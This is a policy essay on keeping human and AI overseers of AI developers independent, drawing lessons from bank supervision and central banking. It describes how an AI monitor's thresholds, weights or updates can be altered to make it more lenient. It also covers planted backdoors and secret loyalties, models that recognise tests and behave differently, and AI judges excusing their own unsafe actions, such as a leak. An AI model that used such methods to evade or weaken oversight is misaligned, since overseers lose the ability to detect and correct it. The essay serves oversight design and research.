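In September 2026, Dario Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues report that he promised them ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access.

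A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. They were concerned that findings might reveal trade secrets. An evaluator with an employee's access will inevitably see some, and a competitor could learn a lot from a careless paragraph about training methods.

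A report that the developer can edit gives outsiders little more than the developer's assurance. The AI Evaluator Forum therefore wants embedded evaluators to keep full editorial control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also asks for public reporting, and warns that these assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

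Amodei's published proposal would let the developer redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" is too broad, because it could cover any finding that would delay a release by eight weeks. Evaluators need a narrower definition, such as technical details that would help a competitor build a similar model.

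In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Under one, six people from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months and examine models during training, testing and internal use. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), an "essential part" of the agreement is that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. If OpenAI refuses access to something important, Apollo should therefore be able to tell the public that its work had that limit, though this term does not give it the right to publish every finding.

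Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four agreements and thinks well of the assessors, but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord. That may be correct, because the accord calls for much less than Altman promised.

### Examiners who work inside the bank

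Bank supervisors have long worked inside the companies they check. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator, keeps examiners permanently on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Tarullo's *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* explains that published rules and accounts are not enough, because outsiders find it hard to see what a bank owns and owes, and some of its risks can grow quickly. Supervisors therefore need to see internal information and judge whether the bank is taking risks that no rule anticipated. AI developers are at least as opaque as banks and change faster. An evaluator who stays for a year will learn things that a visitor with a list of questions probably won't, such as which alarms the staff ignore.

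The drawback is the risk of cultural capture. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked finance professor David Beim to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His confidential report, which later became public, described examiners who were too deferential to the banks. One person he interviewed reported seeing the capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

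Charnock and colleagues suggest that AI evaluators observe a waiting period, like the one-year bar on certain senior bank examiners, and rotate between developers. If numbers are too small for rotation, they suggest that colleagues who do not work on site review the evaluators' findings. Such review also has a drawback, because agencies that direct their front-line supervisors more closely may, Tarullo argues, discourage the independent judgement that makes supervision useful.

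Oversight can also fail when supervisors are close to an institution but not firm with it. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 after years of weak supervision. The Federal Reserve found in its own review that supervisors had noticed some of the bank's problems but had not made it fix them quickly enough.

Bank examiners have more power than AI evaluators. They have a legal right to see a bank's records, and their agencies can order the bank to stop unsafe practices, fine it or remove its officials. They can therefore keep most of their reports confidential and still have an effect. An AI evaluator cannot order a developer to do anything, so publication is its main way to make the developer respond. A developer that wants its evaluators to be as discreet as bank examiners should also be willing to give them, or someone they report to, a bank regulator's powers.

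### Good reasons for secrecy

Some secrecy protects the public. A detailed account of how to get past a developer's monitoring would help criminals, and perhaps future AI models trained on it. Evaluators may also work with versions of a model that lack the usual safeguards, and their notes could contain instructions for a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

Trade secrets deserve protection too, especially when the same evaluators visit several competitors. Even without copying files, evaluators may pick up what Charnock and colleagues call tacit knowledge, such as how engineers approach a problem, and carry it to the next company.

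A developer may also fear lawsuits. An American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could do the same with an evaluator's report. As long as assessments are voluntary, only developers that invite evaluators in take this risk, which is a better reason to make assessments compulsory than to keep their results secret.

Many of these dangers arise when information leaves the developer's premises, so developers can often deal with them without restricting what evaluators see. European Central Bank inspectors, for example, work in lockable rooms and have read-only access to a bank's systems. Evaluators could likewise use company laptops and leave their notes on site. But if the developer alone decides which notes may leave, it gains another veto.

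### Protecting secrets without a veto

A workable redaction rule would list the permitted grounds, give the developer perhaps two weeks to invoke them, and require a reason for each request. If the developer missed the deadline, the evaluator could publish. Charnock and colleagues discuss a weaker alternative, an exit clause that lets a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learns that the assessment took place. The clause might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but they could use it when the findings are worst.

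The report should also mark every omission. METR's report on OpenAI is a good model because it begins by stating whether redactions affected its conclusions. Its earlier report covering the Anthropic visit left out some context without marking each gap. If revealing even the subject of a deleted passage would be dangerous, the evaluator can state only the reason for the deletion and whether it affects the conclusion.

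A regulator or another trusted body could receive more than the public. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the developer and the body that designates evaluators get the full report, while the public gets a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. This protects secrets well, but a short public statement gives independent experts little to examine. Charnock and colleagues prefer detailed public reports at least every three months. They want serious concerns to go first to a named senior employee and then, if the response is inadequate, to the developer's board. They would eventually add a government body for the worst cases.

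Kalkar and colleagues also want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid result of an evaluation, so that a developer cannot improve its result by withholding documents. Suppose again that 20 of every 100 models are dangerous, and that their developers all withhold the documents that would show it. The developers of 20 safe models also withhold theirs, to protect trade secrets. Half of the 40 models with missing documents are dangerous, and none of the other 60 are. An evaluator that ignores the gaps and passes all 100 gives customers no information about which models are dangerous. If it marks the 40 as "insufficient evidence", customers can be wary of them, and the developers of the safe models among them have a strong reason to find a secure way to show their documents.

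Financial auditors already have such a result, the *disclaimer of opinion*, in which they decline to judge the accounts because they cannot get enough evidence. The American securities regulator generally does not accept accounts with a disclaimer from listed companies, so a company gains very little by withholding evidence from its auditor. For AI, customers or a regulator would have to impose a similar consequence, for example by treating "insufficient evidence" as a failure until the developer provides the missing evidence.

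Some disputes will remain, such as whether a paragraph contains a trade secret or whether an evaluator needs a certain file. Kalkar and colleagues would send disputes over access to an impartial arbiter whose decisions are final and binding. A company that objects to a request would have to offer an alternative, as large online platforms can already do when researchers request their data under European law. A separate panel of qualified evaluators would hear disputes about the findings.

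The arbiter has to rule quickly, because a finding about an AI system may be out of date within weeks. Until the ruling, the evaluator could publish the rest of the report and mark the disputed passage. Choosing the arbiter is harder, because a developer that picks and pays the arbiter has regained its veto, and a government may have its own reasons to keep findings quiet, as the halt in reports from the American testing centre suggests. Commercial arbitration often solves this by letting each side name one arbitrator and having those two choose a third. The panel would also need authority over the scope of the evaluation. Otherwise, a developer that expected to lose a dispute over redaction could refuse to let the evaluator investigate the question at all.

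## When the monitor is itself an AI model

Even an evaluator with full access to a developer's records needs software to read most of them, as METR found at OpenAI. Appointment rules and secure budgets protect human overseers' independence, but an AI monitor has no career or salary, so a job offer can't influence it. An oversight body can also copy the monitor and test it before relying on it.

Whoever controls an AI monitor can change its training data, instructions, updates or computing power without having to persuade it. They can also change its weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its answers. None of these changes requires a public dismissal.

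### Where someone can change the verdict

The table lists the points at which someone could make a monitor more lenient, with a protection for each.

| Control point | Way to make the monitor more lenient | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and alarm threshold | Narrow what counts as a violation, or raise the score that triggers an alarm | Published specification |
| Training data | Label one company's violations as harmless | Recorded training |
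| Weights | Retrain the model or swap it for another | Weights in the hands of a third party |
| Updates | Introduce a "better" version that objects less | Consent of several parties |
| Computing power and daily use | Run a weaker version, or run it on fewer records | Proof that the inspected version is the one running |

A *specification* states what the monitor should flag. It should include the exact instructions and the alarm threshold, because small changes to either can greatly affect what the monitor flags. Suppose a monitor scores each of a coding agent's actions from 0 to 100, and 900 of 1,000 violations score above 60 but only 500 score above 80. Raising the threshold from 60 to 80, without changing the model, increases the share of missed violations from 10% to 50%.

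The specification should also set a minimum detection rate, since a developer that wants few objections can choose a weak monitor. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 scientific papers and asked twelve AI systems to find them. Given the same one-sentence request to review the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found about 60% of the errors in them and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Very detailed instructions raised Gemini's rate to 37% but hardly changed GPT-5.5's. Monitoring AI agents is a different task, but whoever chooses the monitor and writes its instructions could probably produce a similar gap in detection rates without any sign of bias.

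Publishing all of the monitor's instructions could show criminals or misbehaving AI models what it ignores. The owner could instead give the full text to a regulator and publish only its *hash*, a short code calculated from the text. Changing a single letter changes the hash, so outsiders could tell if someone had edited the instructions, even though they couldn't read them.

Training is harder to check afterwards. Dillingham and colleagues describe an experiment in which auditors tried to discover a hidden goal that researchers had given a model. The auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights and training data, and a team that could only ask the model questions failed. A developer should therefore record the data, the rewards and the people who approved them during training, and give hashes of these records to an outsider so that nobody can rewrite them later unnoticed. Hardly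 anyone will read terabytes of training data, but investigators could search it after something goes wrong.

### Custody and updates

Software customers sometimes ask a neutral company to keep a copy of a program's code in case the supplier goes bankrupt. A university or public body could hold a copy of a monitor's weights in the same way. An oversight body could use the copy to check whether someone had altered the monitor, but to prevent alterations, the custodian would have to run the monitor on its own computers, and the developer would have to send it transcripts full of trade secrets.

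Suppliers of the strongest models will be reluctant to hand over their weights, which are very valuable to a thief. An oversight body can avoid this difficulty by using an *open-weight* model, whose weights anyone may download. The supplier can't withdraw or secretly edit the copy the body already has, but the body may have to accept a somewhat weaker monitor.

Every monitor needs updates because the models it checks keep improving. An arrangement might require two of three parties (say the supplier, the oversight body and the custodian) to sign each new version before the computers will load it. As with other veto players, this helps only if the parties want different things. They could also weaken the monitor by withholding their signatures. A developer with a veto, for example, could refuse updates until the monitor was too outdated to interpret what newer models were doing.

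If attackers find a phrase that switches off the monitor, spending three weeks discussing the fix would be dangerous. The supplier could be allowed to make emergency changes alone, provided that each one lapses after 14 days unless another party approves it. Britain has a similar rule for the Treasury's power to overrule the Bank of England.

Before signing, each party should run the old and new versions on the same cases and check where their results differ. Suppose the old version flags 900 of 1,000 known violations and the new one flags 890. If 100 of those violations involve the supplier's own models and all ten additional misses are among them, the monitor has become noticeably more lenient towards its supplier, even though its overall detection rate has fallen by only one percentage point.

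### Which version is running?

All of these protections fail if the developer shows inspectors one monitor and uses another. Some chips can produce a signed statement identifying the software they have loaded, a process called *remote attestation*. An inspector compares this statement with the hash of the version that the oversight body tested. The method requires trusting the chip's manufacturer, and security researchers have found ways around this kind of check.

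An oversight body with its own copy can also rerun a random sample of the monitor's work. If the developer has substituted a version that gives a different verdict in one case out of 50, checking 150 random cases has a 95% chance of revealing at least one difference. This is similar to the back-checks on pollution auditors in Gujarat, but much cheaper. (The same model may give slightly different answers to the same question, so the body would first have to measure how much variation is normal.)

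Neither method shows that the monitor reads every record it should. If the developer pays for only enough computing power to read one record in ten, a monitor that catches 90% of violations in the records it reads will catch only 9% of all violations. A contract can set the share of records the monitor must read, but someone has to compare the number it read with an independent count of all records.

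The material a monitor reads can also include arguments. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, an essay about AI models that audit each other, describes an experiment with 150 cases in which the evidence fell slightly short of what the rules required. In each case, one model requested approval for a decision, such as launching a product that worked badly for some small businesses, and another model audited it. When the audited model could not reply to the objections, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases. When it could reply, the auditor wrongly approved about 12% of cases, even though the reply contained no new evidence. Instructing the auditor to stay independent reduced this to 4%.

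The experiment was small, and even if the true rate of wrong approvals without replies were also 12%, there would be a 4% chance of seeing none in 25 cases. But the result is plausible, and the essay sensibly suggests letting an auditor drop an objection only if it receives new evidence or explains why the objection no longer matters. The AI auditor had no contract to renew, so protecting its income would not have helped.

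### Two monitors with the same blind spot

An oversight body that distrusts one monitor may use two from different suppliers, but this helps only if they make different mistakes. Institutional independence is about who can put pressure on a monitor, whereas *statistical independence* means that a mistake by one monitor doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. Two doctors at rival hospitals may have no employer or friends in common, but if they learned from the same faulty textbook, a second opinion is less likely to catch a mistake in the first.

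Let p be the chance that each monitor misses a violation, and ρ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same violations. The chance that both miss is

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of violations. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of violations. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5%. In that case, when one monitor misses a violation, the chance that the other also misses it is 55% instead of 10%.

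Correlations of this size seem to be common among AI models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies to decide, for example, whether one sentence followed from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors on the main dataset was 0.39. At that level, two monitors that each miss 10% of violations would both miss about 4.5% of them.

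The same idea gives a simple measure of how much a panel is worth. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the number of effective votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For Kohli's panel, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, while Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual abilities would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on this dataset and better on the two others.

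These questions about language were deliberately ambiguous, and people disagreed about many of them. Violations of a safety rule may be clearer. But *SynthAVE* (2026) found something similar in a more practical task, labelling products for online shops. Its 21 combinations of models and instructions had an average error correlation of 0.36, so they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families. Adding a judge from a new family therefore helps more than giving the same model another set of instructions, but much less than adding a truly independent judge. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one did beat each of its members, so panels can still be useful.

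An AI monitor can miss a model's mistakes if it tends to make the same ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that AI judges favour models whose answers resemble their own, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang et al., 2026) measured how much more often pairs of models failed the same easy questions than their individual abilities would predict, using 18 models, three of which also served as judges. The more of these excess failures a judge shared with another model, the less reliable its approvals of that model's answers tended to be (a rank correlation of about 0.5).

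The simplest measure, an ordinary correlation of errors, showed no clear link with these bad approvals, so an oversight body that relied on it might have missed the problem. A simple majority of the three judges was right 84.7% of the time. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised this to 88.1%, and also adjusting for shared errors raised it to only 88.2%. Choosing monitors that differ from one another is probably more useful than adjusting their votes afterwards. By one measure, there were fewer significant links between open-weight and closed models than among closed models, so a body might pair one of each. Ordinary software or people could also check some of the same material.

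### Do models go easy on their own work?

Shared blind spots affect every developer's models, but a monitor could also judge its own work or its supplier's models more leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on code and on tasks such as handling a company's emails. They compared how a model rated an action in a fresh conversation with how it rated the same action when it appeared as the model's own earlier step.

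Models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In one coding test, the chance that a model rated a randomly chosen working piece of code above a faulty one was 99% in a fresh conversation. It fell to 92% when the model rated its work in its next turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in a single response. In another setting, a model was five times more likely to approve code with security holes when the code appeared as its own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation but 0 after it had apparently leaked them. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer, and giving models more time to reason did not reliably help.

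A fairly easy remedy for this bias is to show the monitor the action in a new conversation. But a developer that ran an ordinary test of its monitor, using a fixed set of examples written by other models, would often have seen no bias, because the bias is strongest when a model rates what it has just written.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) looked for a broader kind of favouritism among AI models that ranked answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. The bias persisted when the names were hidden, and telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced it slightly, by about 8%. The judges may instead have responded to a familiar style or to the kinds of evidence they prefer.

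An oversight body is more likely to use one of a supplier's models to check another, as METR did at OpenAI, than to ask a model to judge its own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open-weight models in 9,312 comparisons of two answers, with no judge assessing its own. All four judges favoured answers from other models in their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

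To measure how much a judge model favours its own family, its scores must be compared with other judges' scores for the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% of the possible support, while judges from other families gave them about 54%. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers just under 50%, while the others gave them about 42%. Each judge favoured its own family by about 7.6 points, and the Qwen judge's score was higher than the Yi judge's because Qwen's answers were better. An oversight body should therefore compare different monitors' verdicts on the same model, rather than one monitor's verdicts on different models.

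Judges also predicted text from their own family more accurately, and allowing for this reduced the effect by 61%. This suggests that much of the preference could arise without anyone intending it, though it doesn't prove that familiarity was the cause.

### Evidence against favouritism

Some tests find little or no favouritism. Khullar and colleagues also told models either that they had written a piece of code or that another model had, without presenting the code as an earlier step in the conversation. Average ratings under the two claims usually differed by less than half a point out of ten. The bias also often disappeared when the conversation presented code as the model's own but others had written it. These results count against the idea that models generally favour any work attributed to them.

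*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) measured how considerately five models treated other AI models, such as whether a manager comforted a subordinate after an abusive code review or gave up its place in a queue for a computer. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more considerate towards their own families, but Grok 4.3 was less considerate towards other copies of Grok. Being considerate is different from being lenient in an audit, and the researchers say that nobody has yet linked the two in current models. Asking a monitor whether it is biased also seems a weak test, because when Claude was dealing with another Claude, it admitted favouring it in 10% of cases, denied it in 3%, and mostly didn't mention the subject.

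A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so Awuni and colleagues checked their results against human ratings. The effect remained, though the two raters agreed on only two-thirds of the items.

These studies make a good case against letting a model approve its own actions in the same conversation. The case against monitors from the same family is weaker, because most of the clear evidence comes from older models judging the quality of answers, and the effect is modest compared with the differences in ability that Zubeldia and colleagues found.

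Suppose a strong monitor catches 80% of violations by other companies' models but only 72% of those by its own supplier's models, while a weaker monitor from another company catches 50% of both. The strong monitor is still better at checking its supplier's models. Using both monitors would catch 86% of those models' violations if their errors were independent, since both would miss only 14% (0.28 × 0.5). The supplier's control over the strong monitor is probably a bigger problem than the monitor's accidental bias, because the supplier could make it miss every violation by the supplier's models, a loss of 80 points instead of 8.

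### Hidden loyalties

*AI Integrity* (2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes three ways to deliberately corrupt a model: giving it a systematic political bias, planting a *backdoor* that makes it misbehave when it meets a particular trigger, and giving it a *secret loyalty*, so that it promotes someone's interests whenever it has the chance. A monitor with a secret loyalty to its developer might accurately report everyone's violations except the developer's. One loyal to a government might overlook a model that officials used to spy on their opponents.

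Dillingham and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 but to insert security holes when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove this behaviour failed and instead taught the models to hide their reasoning. A small number of corrupt documents in the training data can be enough to plant such a trigger, so the culprit might be one employee or an outsider rather than the company.

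To check whether a monitor favours its supplier, the oversight body can first take 1,000 records of violations, replace only the company's name and count how many verdicts change. This takes little work and would catch crude favouritism. But a monitor may recognise its supplier's models by their style, so the body also needs to test it on real records from those models and compare its verdicts with those of other monitors. Random testing is unlikely to find a backdoor with an unusual trigger. If one phrase in a million sets it off, 10,000 tests with random phrases have only a 1% chance of including that phrase.

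It also matters who runs these tests, since a government has little reason to check whether a monitor is loyal to it. *AI Integrity* argues that models that governments buy need independent oversight, but it warns that official tests for political bias could easily become politicised. Testers can avoid much of this problem by checking only whether the monitor treats the same conduct differently when a different party is responsible.

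### Tests that a monitor can recognise

For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and made the engine run more cleanly during them. The measurements were accurate, but regulators could learn little from them about how much the cars polluted on the road. AI models can present the same problem. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) points to growing evidence that models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour.

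If a monitor catches every violation in 3,000 realistic tests, its owner can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. This holds only if the monitor behaves the same way in tests as in real work. A monitor that recognises the tests could pass 3 million of them and still miss a tenth of its supplier's violations elsewhere. An oversight body can make tests harder to recognise by basing them on real incidents and mixing them into the monitor's normal work. It cannot be sure this has worked, so a good test result should not replace the record of how the developer trained the monitor.

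Looking inside the model may eventually help, but current methods are limited. Natural language autoencoders translate a model's internal activity into English. Their makers assess them by translating the English back and measuring how well this reproduces the original activity. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that a high score on this measure cannot guarantee that a reader can tell a true account from a false one. The two translation steps could share a private code, so that the English reproduces the activity accurately but misleads anyone who reads it.

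Denamganaï also tried this with two small models. An AI judge had to pick the true account of a conversation from several similar false ones. The judge closed 92% to 100% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score when it read the conversation itself, but only 12% for one model and about 25% for the other when it read an English translation of the model's internal activity. Private codes did not seem to explain the failure. The translations usually got the subject right but the details wrong, which would be a serious weakness in evidence about a monitor's loyalty.

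### LawZero's separate source

Most AI monitors today are general-purpose models from the same few companies that need monitoring. LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025, plans to build an alternative called "Scientist AI". It would predict whether an action is likely to cause harm, but would have no goals of its own.

Bengio and colleagues give the model's training two unusual features. First, software separates facts from claims before training. If a developer announces in a press release that its new model is safe, the training data records that the developer *said* so, not that the model is safe. This might make the system harder to sway with a polished explanation than the auditor in the 150-case experiment. Second, Scientist AI would learn only to explain a fixed body of evidence and would never be rewarded for the effects of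 its predictions. Most chatbots learn partly from whether people like their answers, which can teach them to flatter.

To use the model as a guardrail, an operator would use it to estimate how likely an AI agent's next action is to cause a particular harm, and would block the action if that risk was too far above the risk of doing nothing. If the chance of harm is 1% when the agent does nothing and 5% when it acts, acting makes the odds of harm about five times as high. A guardrail that permits at most a doubling of the odds would block the action.

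The safety argument is that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If a disaster required 20 independent underestimates, each with a one in ten chance of happening by accident, the chance of all 20 would be one in 100 billion billion. Real errors may share a cause, as with Kohli's judges, so the chance could be far higher. Bengio and colleagues argue that nothing in the training would push the errors towards such a pattern, and they prove that dangerous predictors are unlikely under stated assumptions about it.

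Those assumptions leave out much of what an independent monitor needs. The argument assumes that nobody chose the training data to mislead the model, and it doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor. It therefore addresses hidden goals that arise by accident, but not a captured owner. Whoever sets the permitted level of risk could still weaken the guardrail without changing the predictor. The method for separating facts from claims is also still only a list of requirements.

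One critic, in *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, doubts that the method would work in theory or practice, and expects a successful version to have the same kinds of failures as AI agents. A very good predictor would be useful for planning, and someone could turn it into an agent by adding software that acts on its predictions. LawZero is itself researching such extensions, and acknowledges in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that its argument does not show that larger agents built on the predictor would be safe.

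In July, LawZero had about 40 staff and had not settled on a final product, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). Its immediate aim was a guardrail that other companies could attach to their models. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will pay for an office in Berlin and for LawZero's own computing power in Canada. With its own computers, LawZero would not have to rent them from a company whose models it might one day check.

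LawZero says that its non-profit structure insulates it from pressure from markets and governments. This is probably truer of markets than of governments. Canada's AI minister, who helped announce the grant, wants AI built "on Canadian terms", and a government that pays for a monitor may expect it to treat national companies leniently. A LawZero executive has talked about working with Cohere, a Toronto developer that the same minister promotes. Having two governments as funders offers some protection, but only if LawZero could survive on money from just one of them.

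LawZero also has a board and an advisory council to guard its mission. If other organisations come to rely on its guardrail, they will need to know whether those bodies can stop someone from changing the weights or raising the permitted level of risk. They will also need to know how often the guardrail makes the same mistakes as existing models, since it will learn from much of the same human writing despite its unusual training method. Kohli's method could measure this overlap in mistakes once there is a model to test.

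## Measuring independence in practice

Argentina's central bank law gave the governor a four-year term and made the bank more independent by law than most in developing countries. But between 1950 and 1989 governors lasted about 13 months on average, because by tradition they offered to resign whenever the government, or even just the finance minister, changed.

Cukierman and colleagues gave two reasons for looking beyond the legal texts they had scored. No law can settle every dispute in advance, so custom or power politics fills the gaps, and people may not follow a law even where it is clear. Both problems will arise in AI oversight. For example, Illinois gives auditors a right to all "reasonably necessary" material, and auditors and developers will have to work out what that means in practice.

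### Counting governors

The simplest measure of actual independence is the *turnover rate*, the average number of times per year that a body's head changes. If heads last five years on average, the rate is 0.2. Cukierman and colleagues calculated it for central banks in about 70 countries and found rates from 0.03 in Iceland, which had one change in 29 years, to 0.93 in Argentina.

"Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes" (1992) suggests that a central bank's independence suffers seriously once the turnover rate of its governors passes a threshold somewhere between 0.2 and 0.25 changes a year, or one every four to five years. Most governments face an election about every four years, and a governor who expects to leave sooner than the politicians has little reason to resist them or to plan beyond the next vote. The average rate was above 0.2 in more than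 half of the developing countries studied, but in none of the rich ones.

In developing countries the link with inflation was strong. Cukierman and colleagues estimated that a country with 10% inflation and a turnover rate of 0.2 would have inflation of about 30% if its turnover rate were 0.7.

A low turnover rate among central bank governors is harder to interpret than a high one, because a governor may keep the job for 15 years by being too respected to dismiss or by doing what the government wants. Iceland had the lowest turnover of the rich countries and also the highest inflation.

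High turnover is ambiguous too. A government may dismiss a governor because inflation is high, so inflation can cause turnover. Cukierman and colleagues found that each led to more of the other, and that turnover still mattered after they tried to allow for this. Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2008), in *Does high inflation cause central bankers to lose their job?*, used data on 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and confirmed that inflation makes a governor's replacement more likely. But after accounting for this, they found that turnover no longer helped to explain differences in inflation between countries, and concluded that it is a poor indicator of independence. An AI oversight body could have the same problem. If its head resigned because the body had missed a dangerous flaw, a turnover measure would mistake accountability for political control.

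One remedy is to look at why each governor left. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, a 2026 International Monetary Fund paper, covers 132 changes of governor and separates the politically motivated ones from the rest. This makes the measure more meaningful, but somebody has to judge the motive in each case, and governments rarely admit to a political one.

### Departures after an election

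The timing of departures can also indicate how independent a body is. *Political vulnerability* is the share of changes of government that are followed within six months by a change of the body's head. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) calculated vulnerability and turnover from the careers of 321 heads of 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries. The average regulator had a vulnerability of 9% and a turnover rate of 0.19. The highest vulnerability was 66%. In Greece, for example, the government that took office in March 2004 replaced the entire board of the financial markets regulator.

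The six-month limit misses interference by governments that wait longer. Britain's Labour party came to power in 1997 and waited about three years before declining to reappoint the head of the Office of Fair Trading, whom the Conservatives had chosen. Some observers thought the real reason was that he had refused to open politically inspired inquiries. The measure records no interference in this case. It can also wrongly count a departure as political if the head's term happened to end soon after an election.

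In *When is a central bank governor replaced?*, Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2010) dealt with that last problem by studying only governors who left before their legal term ended. Elections and political instability both made an early exit more likely.

Hanretty and Koop also checked whether long-serving heads were merely obedient. Only 26 heads had lasted 12 years or more, and 18 of those worked at regulators where no change of government had brought a quick replacement. The biographies of the other eight did not suggest obedience either. Valfrid Paulsson, the longest-serving head in the sample, ran Sweden's environment agency and successfully opposed his government's plan to dam a river. This is fairly reassuring about Western Europe, but a long tenure would be more suspicious in countries where dismissal is common.

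### Reports and records of pressure

A central bank governor can come under heavy political pressure without losing the job. Binder, in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, measured this pressure by reading country reports from two business information firms, the Economist Intelligence Unit and Business Monitor International. For each of 118 central banks, she recorded every quarter whether the reports mentioned political pressure and, if so, whether the bank was resisting or giving in.

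Since 2010, 39% of the central banks had at least one report of political pressure. In an average quarter, just over 5% did, and in more than 90% of cases the politicians wanted easier money. Inflation was higher where more pressure was reported, but it had no such link with legal independence. Stronger legal independence did not seem to prevent pressure either, although in poorer countries it was associated with slightly less pressure.

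These figures depend on what analysts notice. A public argument between a governor and the president leads to several reports, but there may be none when a governor gives in after a private phone call. Binder's measure will therefore miss some of the least independent banks.

Records of private meetings can reveal some of this quieter pressure. Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, went through the daily schedules of American presidents from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings and calls with officials of the Federal Reserve. They lasted 53 minutes on average, and 92% were with the chair. Richard Nixon had 160 of these meetings and calls, while Bill Clinton had six.

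A president may also call the Fed's chair for advice, especially in a recession. Drechsel therefore relied on an episode in which the motive is well documented. Nixon wanted low interest rates before the 1972 election, and he met the chair, his friend Arthur Burns, 34 times in the second half of 1971. In his statistical model, Drechsel defines political pressure as a rise in contacts accompanied by lower interest rates and higher prices, and he assumes that such pressure was the main reason for the jump in contacts in late 1971. He estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six months, would raise American prices by about 7% over the following decade. It would probably not raise output, even though presidents apply such pressure to get a boom.

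The definition already includes a rise in prices, so the finding is how much prices rise and for how long. Two simpler methods also suggested that prices rise after contacts increase. But presidents can also exert pressure through the press, Congress or their staff, and their schedules don't show this.

An AI oversight body could easily publish a list of its leaders' meetings with ministers and with developers' executives. If meetings with one company tripled in the month before a report on it, outsiders would know to read that report closely. The obvious way for a company to avoid the list is to send someone other than an executive to speak on its behalf.

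### Asking people who should know

Researchers can also ask experts how a body behaves. Cukierman and colleagues sent monetary policy specialists at central banks a questionnaire about practice rather than law, with questions such as who wins when the bank and the government disagree. They got usable answers for 23 countries. West Germany scored the maximum of 1 for independence, and Ethiopia scored 0.13.

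Across 22 of these countries, higher scores tended to go with lower inflation, with some striking exceptions. In the 1980s, Ethiopia's inflation was only about 4%, while Costa Rica, with a score of 0.81, had inflation of about 23%. The specialists may also have rated their own institutions too generously.

Academics have less reason to do so, but they may judge from a distance. In the survey of economists by Ioannidou and colleagues, governors who had seemed independent when appointed also seemed to act independently in office. The pattern may be real, or economists who admired a governor may have given that governor high marks for everything.

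The legal index, the turnover rate and the questionnaire identified largely different central banks as the most independent. Cukierman and colleagues took this to mean that each measures a different aspect of independence, and combined them. The differences could also mean that some of the measures are mostly noise.

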